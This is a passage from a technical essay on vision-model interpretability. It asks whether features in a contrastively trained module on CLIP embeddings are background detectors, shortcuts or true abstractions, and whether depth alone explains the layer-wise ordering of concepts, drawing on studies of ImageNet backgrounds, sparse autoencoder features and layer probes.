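The effects of background and subject are differences between averages, like the effects of use and look in the test for fasteners.

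The interaction is the difference that water makes behind a duck minus the difference that it makes behind a car:

$$I = (a_{\text{duck, water}} - a_{\text{duck, road}}) - (a_{\text{car, water}} - a_{\text{car, road}}).$$

For the first neuron, the interaction is (9 − 1) − (8 − 0) = 0, so water has the same effect with either subject. A background feature should have a large effect of background, a small effect of subject and an interaction near zero.

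The interaction is necessary to distinguish the neurons in the last two columns. Both have an effect of 4 for background and 4 for subject, but one is active only when a duck and water appear together, while the other is fully active when either is present. A neuron for aquatic subjects in general would give the pattern in the second column, because a car in water is still not an aquatic subject.

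Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built the well-known Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). They pasted water birds and land birds onto pictures of water and land, and put 95 per cent of the water birds in the training set on water. A classifier can do well on average by recognising the water, so they also measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background.

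Pasting has its own effect on a network, so the experiment has to control for it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish. They pasted each foreground onto a background from another image. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet was right for 96.2 per cent of the original pictures, 82.3 per cent of those with a new background from the same class, and 76.3 per cent of those with a background from a random class. Changing the class of the background accounted for only 6 points of the total 19.9-point drop. The other 13.9 came from the editing, which can leave rough edges, or from the move to a different background of the same class. In the test with ducks and cars, the researcher should therefore paste the duck onto water too, instead of using an ordinary photograph of a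 duck on a pond.

### Why the embedding gives no map

Each neuron in Tang and colleagues' module gives one number for the whole image, so its activation on a picture of a duck on water can't show whether it is responding to the duck or the water. To find out, a researcher has to edit the picture, run it through CLIP and the module again, and compare the activations.

The simplest edit is to hide one region of the image at a time. For example, if a neuron's activation is 9 for a picture of a duck on water, stays at 9 when the duck is hidden, and falls to 1 when the water is hidden, the neuron depends on the water. In 2022, Mazda Moayeri and colleagues made a milder edit by adding noise to either the foreground or the background, and compared how much each change reduced a classifier's accuracy.

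Hiding an object completely is difficult, because a black patch in the shape of a duck still shows that there was a duck. Xiao and colleagues therefore cut out a rectangle around the object and filled the picture with repeated strips of the background. Even the size of the rectangle revealed something about the object. A model trained only on foregrounds against black backgrounds reached about 23 per cent accuracy on pictures without foregrounds, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

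They chose not to fill the gap with a neural network, because the network may have learned to put an insect on a damaged flower. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) did use one in *How Far Is Too Far?*, with people supervising the results. Their method gives more natural backgrounds, but it could leave some hint of the missing object.

A model's summary of a whole image can also lose information that is present in its patches. Bersch and colleagues tested a vision transformer on images of objects with mismatched backgrounds. The model classifies each image from a single summary token, a list of numbers that collects information from all the patches. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the right object. Using the evidence from the patches to re-rank the model's answers raised its accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the same sample of images. This model was not CLIP, but if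 CLIP's summary has a similar weakness, a neuron that takes the embedding as input could depend more on the water, and less on the duck, than the patches would suggest.

### "Elsewhere" concepts

Even when a feature's activation map is available, it can highlight the wrong region. The clearest examples are the "Elsewhere" concepts that Fel and colleagues found among the 32,000 SAE features of DINOv2. In a photograph of a rabbit on grass, such a feature is active on many patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. Removing the rabbit makes the feature inactive across the whole image, including on the grass, yet a researcher looking at the original map would probably label the feature "grass" or "background".

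Fel and colleagues tested this with a method called RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records the feature's activation each time. They used 8,000 masked versions for each explanation. A region's score is the average activation over the versions in which it stayed visible.

The method separates where a feature is active from what it depends on. Suppose the picture has only two regions, rabbit and grass. The feature's total activation is 8 with both visible, 6 with only the rabbit visible, and 0 with only the grass or with neither. The rabbit's score is (8 + 6)/2 = 7 and the grass's is (8 + 0)/2 = 4, so the rabbit matters more, although the feature is never active on it. In the real tests too, the animal was consistently the most important region.

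RISE needs only one number per image, so Tang and colleagues could apply it to their water neuron without a map. If the water scored highest behind many different subjects, the case that the neuron is a background feature would be much stronger.

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, an Elsewhere concept was among the three most important features for classification. The classifier that Fel and colleagues studied is linear and uses the average of all the patches together with a summary token. A feature's contribution to a class depends on its average activation multiplied by how well its direction matches the classifier's weights for that class, so a weak response over a large area can contribute more than a strong response on the animal. For example, if a rabbit feature has an activation of 3 on 40 of the 256 patches, an Elsewhere feature has an activation of 1 on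 200 of them, and both match the class with a weight of 0.5, the rabbit feature adds 0.23 to the score and the Elsewhere feature adds 0.39.

Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a kind of negation, signaling that a patch is not the object but that the object is somewhere in the image. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the model spreads evidence for the object over other patches, which they suggest could help when something partly hides the animal. On either reading, Elsewhere concepts are not background features, because they depend on the subject. In a crossed test with rabbits and cars on grass and sand, they should show a large effect of subject.

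It is less certain that a particular Elsewhere concept belongs to DINOv2 itself rather than to one training run of the SAE. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs from different random starting points on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, a model trained on images and text. Li removed a feature found by one SAE, then separately removed the closest match found by another, and compared the changes in the model's output. The second removal closely reproduced the effect of the first for only 12 to 70 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, layer and number of features. Fel and colleagues reduced this worry by using a type of SAE designed to be more stable, and they saw the same pattern across many classes.

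### Local and global features in CLIP

Features also differ in how much of an image they draw on. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this a feature's information scope in *Beyond Semantics*, and measured it for SAE features of CLIP's patches. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and made two overlapping crops of each, shifted by one patch. The overlapping part has the same pixels in both crops. If the feature responds to local content, its activation map should move with that content. If it depends on the wider image, the map may change.

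They measured the change with the earth mover's distance, the least total distance the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other. They divided this by the diagonal of the overlapping area and averaged the result over the five images. CLIP ViT-L/14, the version that Tang and colleagues used, normally divides an image into 16 by 16 patches, so the overlap is 15 by 15 and its diagonal is 15√2, or about 21.2. A feature that stays on the same patch of fur scores 0. A feature whose activation all jumps to a patch three columns across and four rows down moves a distance of 5, so it scores 5/21.2, or about 0.24. Ro and colleagues set the boundary for this model at 0.20, so the second feature would count as global. Of the model's 32,768 features, 27,887 were local and 4,881 were global.

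A background feature is not necessarily global. A feature for water could be local, active on exactly the patches that show water and moving with them when the crop shifts. Ro and colleagues suggest that a higher-resolution version of CLIP has local features like this, tied to background regions.

Global features can also be mistaken for background features, because they are most active on a few patches with unusually large activations. Earlier research had found that these patches often lie in uniform background areas but carry information about the whole image instead of their own content. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the global features had an average activation of about 172 on such patches and 2.7 on the others. A feature's map could therefore highlight an empty patch of sky even if the feature has nothing to do with the sky.

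Ro and colleagues also removed each group of features and trained simple linear models on what was left. One task was labeling every part of a scene, including surroundings such as sky and water. The score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, was 26.7 with all the features of CLIP ViT-L/14, 26.4 without the global features and 13.9 without the local ones. If CLIP represented surroundings mainly with global features, removing them should have lowered the score more. But the score is an average over many kinds of region, so a loss for one of them could go unnoticed.

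These results describe CLIP's patches, while Tang and colleagues' module receives the embedding of the whole image. All of the module's neurons are therefore global in the sense that any part of the picture can affect them. Because this is true of both the eggnog neuron and the water neuron, it alone is no reason to expect background features.

### How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training images because two things usually occur together, and fails when they don't. One example is recognising ducks by the water around them.

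Xiao and colleagues found that backgrounds contain plenty of information for classifying images. Models trained only on backgrounds classified about 40 to 50 per cent of ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures correctly. Ordinary models used this information too. Replacing backgrounds of the right class with random ones lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine classes. For about 35 per cent of the images, a model trained on the nine classes was right about the original picture but wrong when the foreground had a random background.

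They found that 87.5 per cent of foregrounds could be misclassified as the class of the background. This is a worst-case figure, because it counts a foreground if even one of the available backgrounds had this effect. But the most misleading insect background alone made a classifier label 52 per cent of the non-insect foregrounds as insects.

Bersch and colleagues graded backgrounds by how well they match the object, instead of only sorting them into matching and random. They combined objects from 918 ImageNet classes with 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairs by how different the object's class was from the background's original class, which they measured by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for the two classes. Accuracy fell in all 35 models they tested, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairs to the most different. CLIP followed the same trend,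 so training on captions doesn't remove the dependence on backgrounds.

Natural scenes mostly lowered accuracy as the mismatch grew, but some scenes of human surroundings raised it. Bersch and colleagues also got different curves when they ranked the pairs by distance in WordNet or by CLIP's text embeddings. The steady decline therefore depends on measuring the kind of similarity that image classifiers learn, and a mismatch in meaning alone doesn't guarantee it.

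Annotators can help identify which features are shortcuts. For Salient ImageNet (2022), Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi showed people images that strongly activated a neuron, with the relevant regions highlighted, and asked whether the neuron responded to the object itself or to something that accompanied it. The method depends on the highlighted regions being right, and Elsewhere concepts show that they can be wrong.

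### An abstraction or a shortcut

A water neuron could be called an abstraction in one sense, because it ignores the subject. It could also be useful. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use the surroundings too, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. They found that more accurate classifiers were better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by them, so using the surroundings need not make a model unreliable. Bersch and colleagues add that models make sensible guesses from backgrounds alone. When six representative models named the wrong class for an empty background, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. Across all 35 models, such answers were 8.9 times as common as expected by chance.

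A shortcut is especially plausible in Tang and colleagues' module because of how they trained it. Each coarse category has its own small three-layer network, which shares no weights with the others. Suppose one category is boats, and a neuron in its network responds to any picture with water. The neuron can meet the training objective well without responding to boats at all, just as a neuron that responds equally to all drinks can, because a pair of boats at sea activates it more strongly than a boat paired with a lorry.

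After training, Tang and colleagues ranked images from every class for each neuron. A neuron that had learned water as a sign of boats would also respond to ducks and orcas, so its top images would show varied subjects in front of water. They present this same pattern as an abstract environmental feature.

Broad training categories may add to the effect, since the members of a category such as "fish" share typical surroundings. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training models on the same images with either 144 narrow classes or 9 broad ones. The models with broad classes depended more on the background, but only by 2.3 percentage points, so category breadth is probably a minor cause.

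A neuron can be both an abstraction and a shortcut, because being an abstraction depends on what it responds to and being a shortcut depends on how the network uses it. A perfect water detector responds to water whatever the subject of the image, but a classifier can still misuse it to recognise ducks. The crossed design can establish whether the neuron responds to water. Tang and colleagues would have to change the training images to find out whether it arose as a shortcut.

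Xiao and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on foregrounds with random backgrounds. It was right for only about 15 per cent of pictures without foregrounds, barely better than guessing. On foregrounds with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a model trained on the original pictures. Tang and colleagues could train a new module on CLIP embeddings of such images, in which water is no more common behind boats than behind lorries. If the third layer still developed neurons for water, the link between water and boats could not be the reason. If those neurons disappeared, the environmental features would be due more to which backgrounds photographers tend to include with each object than to any tendency of the third layer towards abstraction.

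## What the layers of trained vision models contain

If late layers tend towards backgrounds in general, ordinary vision models should show the same tendency. Researchers have examined the layers of these models by labelling neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, testing what a simple decoder can read from each layer, and checking which images a layer places close together. Most results suggest that later layers respond to more complex things, but they conflict on whether the categories become narrower or broader.

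### Colours first, objects later

The first systematic count of concepts by layer dates from 2017. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a set of images with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each neuron of a convolutional network, they took the 0.5 per cent of image positions with the highest activations and compared this region with the labelled pixels for every concept:

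$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the neuron's region and the concept's}}{\text{pixels in either region}}.$$

A neuron counted as a detector if this score exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a neuron's region covers 2,000 pixels and dogs cover 8,300, with 400 pixels in common, the score is 400/9,900, or 0.0404. The neuron therefore counts as a dog detector even though 80 per cent of its region lies outside the dogs.

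Colours and textures dominated the first two of the five convolutional layers in two copies of AlexNet, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise places. More detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth layer. The copy trained on places had more detectors for high-level concepts than the one trained on objects, so what the layers contained depended on training as well as depth.

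The method worked less well for early layers. In the places network, raters accepted the automatic label for 37 per cent of the neurons that people could interpret in the first layer, and 71 per cent in the fifth. Bau and colleagues explain that their colour and texture labels could describe only a minority of the early neurons.

They also replaced the 256 neurons of the fifth layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained exactly the same information but matched 80 per cent fewer concepts. In that network, at least, single neurons were much easier to interpret than random directions, which gives some support to reading a layer neuron by neuron. This is consistent with the finding that SAE features are even easier to interpret, because an SAE's directions aren't random.

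Dorszewski and colleagues also labelled neurons in transformers, using single words. In each layer, they kept only the neurons whose label fitted better than the layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768. They then sorted the remaining 1,450 words into categories. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four models and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and accounted for almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle of one model trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Objects and natural things, including animals, dominated the late layers. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed much the same sequence.

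The number of different concepts also rose, from under 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. In the first layer of the transformer trained on class labels, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas a late-layer label usually occurred only once or twice. Some of this increase must come from the list of available labels, which contains 449 words for objects and machines but only 45 for colours. It has enough words to give 300 neurons different object labels, but not different colour labels. Two of the "green" neurons might respond to quite different shades.

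As a separate check, the researchers used a program trained on human ratings to score the visual complexity of the five images that most activated each neuron. Average complexity rose steadily with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped and rose again at the end. This is weaker evidence than the labels, because a crowded street scene can activate a neuron that responds only to red.

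The content of late layers also depends on the task. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the transformers further to classify blood cells, colours and textures increased, objects decreased, and the late layers contained fewer different concepts. Objects therefore appear last in these models partly because most of their training images show objects.

### The middle layers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers labelled 200 SAE features per layer by hand in CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on class labels, about 6,600 in total. They cross-checked one another's labels and grouped similar features. In the transformer trained on class labels, the features changed from colours and lines in earlier layers to parts of objects and then whole objects in later ones, which agrees with the automatic labels.

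In their blind ratings, features in the early and late layers were easier to interpret than those in the middle layers. The researchers found that middle-layer features were often more abstract, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point where parallel lines seem to meet. If that is right, the most abstract features of a vision transformer may be in the middle layers. But some of these features may have no clear meaning, and the raters may have been generous in calling them abstract.

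Some features in the early layers are also independent of the subject. The researchers found position detectors, which are active on one row, column or patch of the image, whatever it shows. These detectors are at least as independent of the foreground as Tang and colleagues' water neuron, but they are sharpest near the input, and their responses spread over a wider area in deeper layers. Independence from the foreground therefore doesn't generally increase with depth.

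In the sixth layer, halfway through the label-trained transformer, one feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals. It is less complex than a feature for a whole animal because it represents only a part. It is also more general than a later-layer feature for one breed of dog because it covers many species.

### Features that skip layers, disappear or move

A feature that researchers find in a late layer need not have formed there. ResNet50, like vision transformers, has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

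$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell\big(f_\ell(x)\big).$$

Here *f*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*) is the activity that enters block ℓ for image *x*, and *g*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the new computation in that block. If an early block produces a value of 3 in the "sea" direction and later blocks add nothing in that direction, the value is still 3 at the end.

Fel and colleagues studied 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, comparing the 100 simplest with the 100 most complex. The simple ones included sky, sea and grass. From about the third block onwards, the residual connection carried nearly all the information about the simple features, while the complex ones built up gradually along both the residual connection and the main path. A researcher who examined only the second-to-last layer could easily conclude that the network needs many layers to recognise the sea, when it does much of that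 work in its early layers.

Late layers can also lose information. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained a linear decoder for each layer of a 12-block transformer that had been trained on class labels. The decoders predicted whether each patch contained a boundary between regions and how far its contents were from the camera (depth).

| Layer | Boundaries: average precision (higher is better) | Distance: average error in metres (lower is better) |
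|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first block) | 0.456 | 1.127 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.076 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.992 |

Sanghavi reports that boundaries peak at layer 5 and distance at layer 8, and treats this gap as the main result. The gap is weak evidence that boundaries come first, because the distance errors at layers 5 and 8 are equal to the last digit reported. It also disappeared when the decoder was a small neural network, with boundaries clearest at layers 6 and 7 and distance at layer 6. The layers where decoding improves are better evidence of the order than the layers where it peaks. By layer 3, the linear decoder had made 96 per cent of its total improvement on boundaries but only 20 per cent of its improvement on distance. By layer 4, where the distance error was 0.887 metres, it had made 95 per cent of its improvement on distance. Boundaries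 do seem to come first, but by about one layer instead of three.

The decline at the end is much clearer. At layer 12, the boundary score was barely above the 0.593 scored by a network with random weights. Information about the layout of a scene was therefore easiest to read in the middle of this network. Sanghavi suggests that the last block specialises in telling classes apart and discards geometry.

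The network's later blocks apparently recompute distance from the rest of the activity, whereas simple features in ResNet50 just pass along the residual connections. Sanghavi took pairs of images, replaced the activity encoding distance in one with that from the other, and measured how long the change lasted. A change at layer 8 kept 76 per cent of its effect at layer 9 and 18 per cent at layer 12. This shows that the network maintains information about distance, but not that it uses this information to name objects.

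Features can also move between layers during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small 12-block transformer for 300 passes through ImageNet and trained SAEs on its layers at many points during that training. They then looked for each feature in other layers and at other times. When a feature moved, it usually moved towards earlier layers, by as much as 2.5 layers on average during the periods of most movement. At any point, at most 4 per cent of features moved deeper. Most of the movement happened early in training, and the deeper layers settled first.

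Fel and colleagues similarly found that, as ResNet50 trained, the features that mattered most for classification became available at earlier layers. The layer where a feature appears therefore depends partly on when training stopped. There is no sign in the migration study that this movement depends on the kind of feature, since features for single classes moved in much the same way as the rest.

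### From broad groups to single classes

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, studied which images produce similar activity in a layer, without interpreting any neurons. They ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, through ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers. At selected layers, they found each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours, the photographs with the most similar activity, and calculated the share that belonged to the same class as the original photograph.

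The share of an image's neighbours from its own class was only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 within the last ten layers. In all six convolutional networks compared, this share stayed low for most of the network and climbed steeply near the end. Even at layer 142, it was some 30 times what chance would give, since a random neighbour would be from the same class about one time in 300.

Doimo and colleagues also looked for density peaks, which are regions where many images lie close together. The input had two large peaks, roughly one for light photographs and one for dark ones. By layer 34 these had merged into a single peak, with a few very plain images, such as dots on a uniform background, at its centre. One of these plain images was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs.

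Two peaks appeared again at layer 97. Doimo (2025) describes them as animals and objects in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work. Peaks for the final classes emerged around layer 140. The network thus separates broad groups before single classes, almost the opposite of a progression from Golden Retrievers to dogs to animal scenes.

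The first split may partly reflect the surroundings as well as the subject. Animals and artefacts together make up 95 per cent of the ImageNet photographs, and people photograph most wild animals outdoors and much furniture indoors, so a split by surroundings would look much like a split by subject. Testing this would require images of animals on indoor backgrounds and furniture on grass.

Doimo found a sequence similar to ResNet152's in a vision transformer, but it was more gradual and the peaks appeared by the middle of the network. In Image GPT, which learned to generate images without labels, the peaks did not match ImageNet's classes, although nearest neighbours often shared a class in the middle layers. ResNet152 therefore probably sorts images into classes late and abruptly largely because it was trained to separate those classes at its last layer.

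### From single classes to broad groups

Features in DINOv2 seem to show the opposite trend. Olson and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 12,288 features on the summary token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. In early layers, the token held almost no information about the image and a linear classifier could not use it, so they compared only layers 24, 28, 32 and 36.

At layer 24, most features responded to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. In later layers, more and more features covered whole WordNet categories. Ninety features at layer 36 each responded to every ImageNet class in a category of two or more classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. One sentence in the paper's discussion says that early layers aligned better with the WordNet hierarchy, but the results show the reverse, and the introduction also places the hierarchy in later layers.

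Ninety features are less than 1 per cent of the layer's total. Few features were active in the earlier layers, so the increase may simply reflect more chances in the later layers to find one that covered a whole category. Olson and colleagues show how the features are distributed but don't compare the share of active features that cover a whole category at each layer.

The layer-24 features for "many dissimilar classes" could include background features, because a feature for water behind the subject would give the same result. If so, DINOv2 has background features before it has features for groups such as whales. Nobody has checked this in the published results, and the features could equally be polysemantic.

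Järve and colleagues found opposite trends across the layers of two transformers. They measured label entropy, which is low when a feature is active for few labels and high when it is active for many. Entropy was higher in the later layers of the transformer trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but higher in the earlier layers of the one trained on Mixed 10, a set of ImageNet photographs with broader labels.

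They suggest the size of their SAEs is responsible. Each SAE had 960 features, too few for one feature per ImageNet class but plenty for the broader labels of Mixed 10. The labels could also contribute. A feature that responds equally to all dogs looks narrow in a dataset with a single "dog" label, where its entropy is 0, but broad in a dataset with separate labels for 120 breeds, where its entropy is log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits.

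Features became more class-specific during training. After one pass through ImageNet, 70 of the 825 classified active features (8 per cent) responded mainly to one class, and none responded mainly to a small group of related classes. After 300 passes, 461 of 1,406 (33 per cent) were specific to one class and 42 (3 per cent) to a group. The count for groups is probably too low, because the classification rule allowed at most ten classes in a group. A feature for all 120 dog breeds would have counted as "other".

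### Two kinds of change

The table sets out the direction of change in each study.

| Study | Model | From earlier to later layers | Complexity | Breadth of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet | Colours and textures, then parts and objects | Rises | Not measured |
| Dorszewski and colleagues | Four transformers, ResNet50 | Colours, textures, then objects and animals | Rises | Narrower |
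| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Label-trained transformer | Colours and lines, then parts and objects | Rises | Mixed |
| Fel and colleagues | ResNet50 | Simple features persist while complex ones build up | Rises, but simple features remain | Not measured |
| Sanghavi | Label-trained transformer | Boundaries, then distance, then a loss of both | Rises, then geometry fades | Not measured |
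| Doimo and colleagues | ResNet152 | Animals and objects, then single classes | Not measured | Narrower |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2 | Single classes or mixtures, then related groups | Not measured | Broader |
| Järve and colleagues | Small transformer | Depends on the dataset | Not measured | Broader with 1,000 classes, narrower with Mixed 10 |

The most secure result is that features become more complex in later layers, because this holds across architectures and across training and measurement methods. The results conflict only in the last column.

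The two results differ partly because they measure different things. Doimo and colleagues measured how a layer arranges whole images, while Olson and colleagues counted the classes that single features respond to. A layer can be narrow by the first measure and broad by the second. Suppose a photograph of a terrier produces a value of 1 for a "dog" feature and 2 for a "terrier" feature. A spaniel produces 1 for "dog" and 2 for "spaniel", and a ferry produces 1 for "boat" and 2 for "ferry". Two terriers are then at distance 0, a terrier and a spaniel at √8 (about 2.8), and a terrier and a ferry at √10 (about 3.2). A terrier's nearest neighbours are other terriers, so the images cluster by class even though the layer has a feature that responds to all dogs.

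ResNet152's last layer has something like this structure. Its peaks correspond to single classes, but the peaks of related classes lie near one another, and Doimo could reconstruct the broader groups from the peaks' positions. "Narrower" in that study therefore means that the network added fine distinctions while keeping the coarse ones.

This explains how both results can be true of a late layer, but not why DINOv2 has so few features for groups of classes at layer 24, 60 per cent of the way through, when ResNet152 already separates animals from objects at 64 per cent. One possible reason is that DINOv2 was trained without labels. Another is that DINOv2 may represent groups of classes in its patches well before it represents them in the summary token.

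### Objects, functions and backgrounds

None of these studies found objects first, then functions, then backgrounds. The closest match is *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which reports colours and simple textures in early layers, objects in middle layers and whole scenes in deeper ones. The team trained SAEs on six of the 24 layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, which Tang and colleagues also used, as part of a tool for finding out why vision-language models make mistakes.

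That gives two of the three stages in the reported order. However, Lim and colleagues base this brief observation on example images and give no counts. They chose layer 18 for their case studies because its features matched objects so well, and the only deeper layer they examined was layer 22. The change to scenes must therefore come very late, if there is a clear change at all.

A scene includes more than its background. Lim and colleagues describe the late features as responding to "scene-level events", and an event includes whoever takes part in it. Dorszewski and colleagues' results for a smaller version of CLIP fit this description. In its late layers, about 25 per cent of the labelled neurons had labels for activities, such as golf, fishing or cooking, possibly because captions often mention what people are doing. The share of labels for places and buildings stayed roughly constant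 across the layers of most models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, but if later layers responded more to backgrounds, it would have peaked in the last ones.

Natural backgrounds are harder to trace in those counts because "natural elements and organisms" is a single category. It would presumably include neurons labelled "water" as well as those labelled "elephant", so its growth in late layers could come from subjects, surroundings or both. The complexity scores are more informative. In ResNet50, sea, sky and grass were readable in early layers, well before ears and whiskers, and remained readable through the last layer.

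Functional features are missing because most of these studies had no category for them. Network Dissection has labels for what things are and what they are made of, but not for what they are used for. The activity labels in CLIP come closest, though a neuron labelled "fishing" may respond to rods, boats or people beside a lake without grouping objects by use. At layer 36, DINOv2 has features for woodwind instruments and warships, which people define partly by use, but flutes and oboes also look alike because both are long tubes with keys. These studies therefore can't rule out a stage of functional features in the middle of a network.

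Even if Lim and colleagues are right about CLIP, the order they describe doesn't directly apply to Tang and colleagues' module. The module receives the embedding that CLIP computes after all 24 layers. If CLIP has already moved from objects to scenes by then, a first layer in the module that responds to eggnog goes back to objects.

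## Does depth alone produce the order?

No other vision model has clearly shown objects, then functions, then backgrounds, so the cause of the order probably lies in the module itself. Tang and colleagues write that "the ordering emerges from depth alone". They don't set out the reasoning in full, but it seems to rest on four premises:

1. No label tells a layer how abstract its features should be.
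2. Every layer trains on the same objective.
3. Apart from their depth, the layers do not differ in any way that matters.
4. The features become more abstract from layer to layer.

If all four are true, only depth is left to explain the order. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. If two cases agree in everything except one circumstance, and an effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. The inference fails if the cases also differ in any other way.

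A fairer reading of "depth alone" is that stacking layers is enough to produce the order, provided the layers learn in the same way from the same data. The phrase can't be meant quite literally, because a stack of untrained layers is also deep. Even if the features do become more abstract, in the sense of depending less on the main subject, the other premises still need checking.

### Labels and captions

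GCFF doesn't label any layer "specific" or "functional", but someone has to choose how coarse its categories are, and that choice sets a level of generality. A neuron meets the training objective well if it responds equally to everything in its category, so the objective rewards a neuron for terriers when the category is "terriers" and a neuron for animals when it is "animals".

The same categories can produce an order across layers if each layer's features match them more closely than the last layer's. This would answer a good objection that Tang and colleagues could raise, that categories shared by all three layers can't explain a difference between them. A first-layer neuron reads CLIP's embedding along one direction and may cover only part of a category. A second-layer neuron can combine several of these parts, and a third-layer neuron can combine more. Features would then broaden with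 depth until they matched the category, so depth would matter, but the labels would determine the end point.

If this account is right, a module with narrower categories should end with narrower features. The account does not explain neurons that respond to water behind any subject, since they are broader than a category such as boats.

CLIP's captions are another source of supervision. Someone describing a photograph may write "terrier", "dog" or "a day at the beach", so training on captions encouraged CLIP to represent settings and several levels of generality before anyone trained a module on it. The captions could explain why the concepts of a terrier and a beach are both available to the module, but not why the beach appears in its third layer and the terrier in its first.

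### Where the fastener set comes from

Most of the coarse categories for ImageNet must be small. If the 120 dog breeds form one category, the others average only 2.9 classes. The fastener neuron's top images show five kinds of object, which could all come from one fairly large category or from several. Every neuron belongs to the group for one category, so Tang and colleagues could show which is true by listing the classes in this neuron's category.

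If chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks share one training label, the neuron would have learned that grouping from the label.

Suppose instead that the neuron belongs to a category that includes chains but not the other four kinds of object. Padlocks still reach the chain group in negative pairs, where training pushes the neuron's activation down, but only weakly. If the program draws the second image of each negative pair at random from the other categories, about one in 1,000 of these images shows a padlock, and about one in 250 shows any of the four other kinds of object. A neuron trained on chains could easily go on responding to padlocks because CLIP gives the two similar embeddings and training rarely corrects this response, in which case the grouping would come from CLIP.

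Neither explanation accounts for the neuron's place in the second layer. But in both cases, something other than depth brings the objects together.

The eggnog neuron raises a similar problem. With so few classes per category, some categories may well contain only one class. If eggnog is the only class in its category, the labels alone would be enough to make a neuron in its group respond specifically to eggnog.

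### Comparing different categories

The category groups share no weights, so a second-layer neuron receives input only from the first-layer neurons in its own group. The eggnog and fastener neurons probably belong to different categories. If so, the fastener neuron receives no input from the eggnog neuron's group, and a comparison between the two neurons varies the category as well as the layer.

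This could create an apparent order even if depth had no effect. The table gives invented scores for three categories. Each score is the share of pairs among a neuron's top images whose main subjects belong to different classes.

| Category | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hardware | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Boats | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

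The scores don't change with depth in any row. But a researcher who picks a drinks neuron from the first layer, a hardware neuron from the second and a boats neuron from the third will report scores rising from 0.10 to 0.80 to 0.95. On ImageNet, each layer of the module has at least one neuron per category, or about 300 in total, and Tang and colleagues selected 20 per layer. The categories of the selected neurons could easily differ from layer to layer.

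The solution is to follow each category through its own three layers. The ImageNet module contains about 300 small networks, so this would give about 300 comparisons that hold the category fixed, without new training. If the features broadened with depth in most of these comparisons, the choice of categories could not be the reason.

### Other differences between layers

The layers may also differ in width, and a narrower layer could learn broader features. Tang and colleagues give each layer its own number of neurons in their formulas, but they don't report the numbers they used. Suppose a category contains four kinds of drink and has four neurons in the first layer but only one in the third. Each first-layer neuron can specialise in one drink. If the third-layer neuron responded only to eggnog, the positive pairs of other drinks would stay below the goodness threshold, so training would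 push the neuron to respond to all four.

The layers also may not all train on the same kind of pairs. GCFF builds on the self-contrastive method of Chen and colleagues, who describe two ways of preparing pairs for later layers. One adds two images at the start and passes the result up through the layers. The other collects the previous layer's outputs for images paired with themselves and combines these outputs into new pairs. Suppose that a first-layer neuron's weighted sum is −3 for one image and 3 for another. Under the first method, the sums cancel and the second layer receives 0. Under the second, pairing each image with itself gives sums of −6 and 6, which the neuron outputs as 0 and 6, so the second layer receives 6.

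Chen and colleagues used the first procedure for the second layer of their CIFAR-10 network and the other for the third, because each worked better at that depth. Tang and colleagues don't report which procedure they used, but if they did the same, their third layer learned from a different kind of input.

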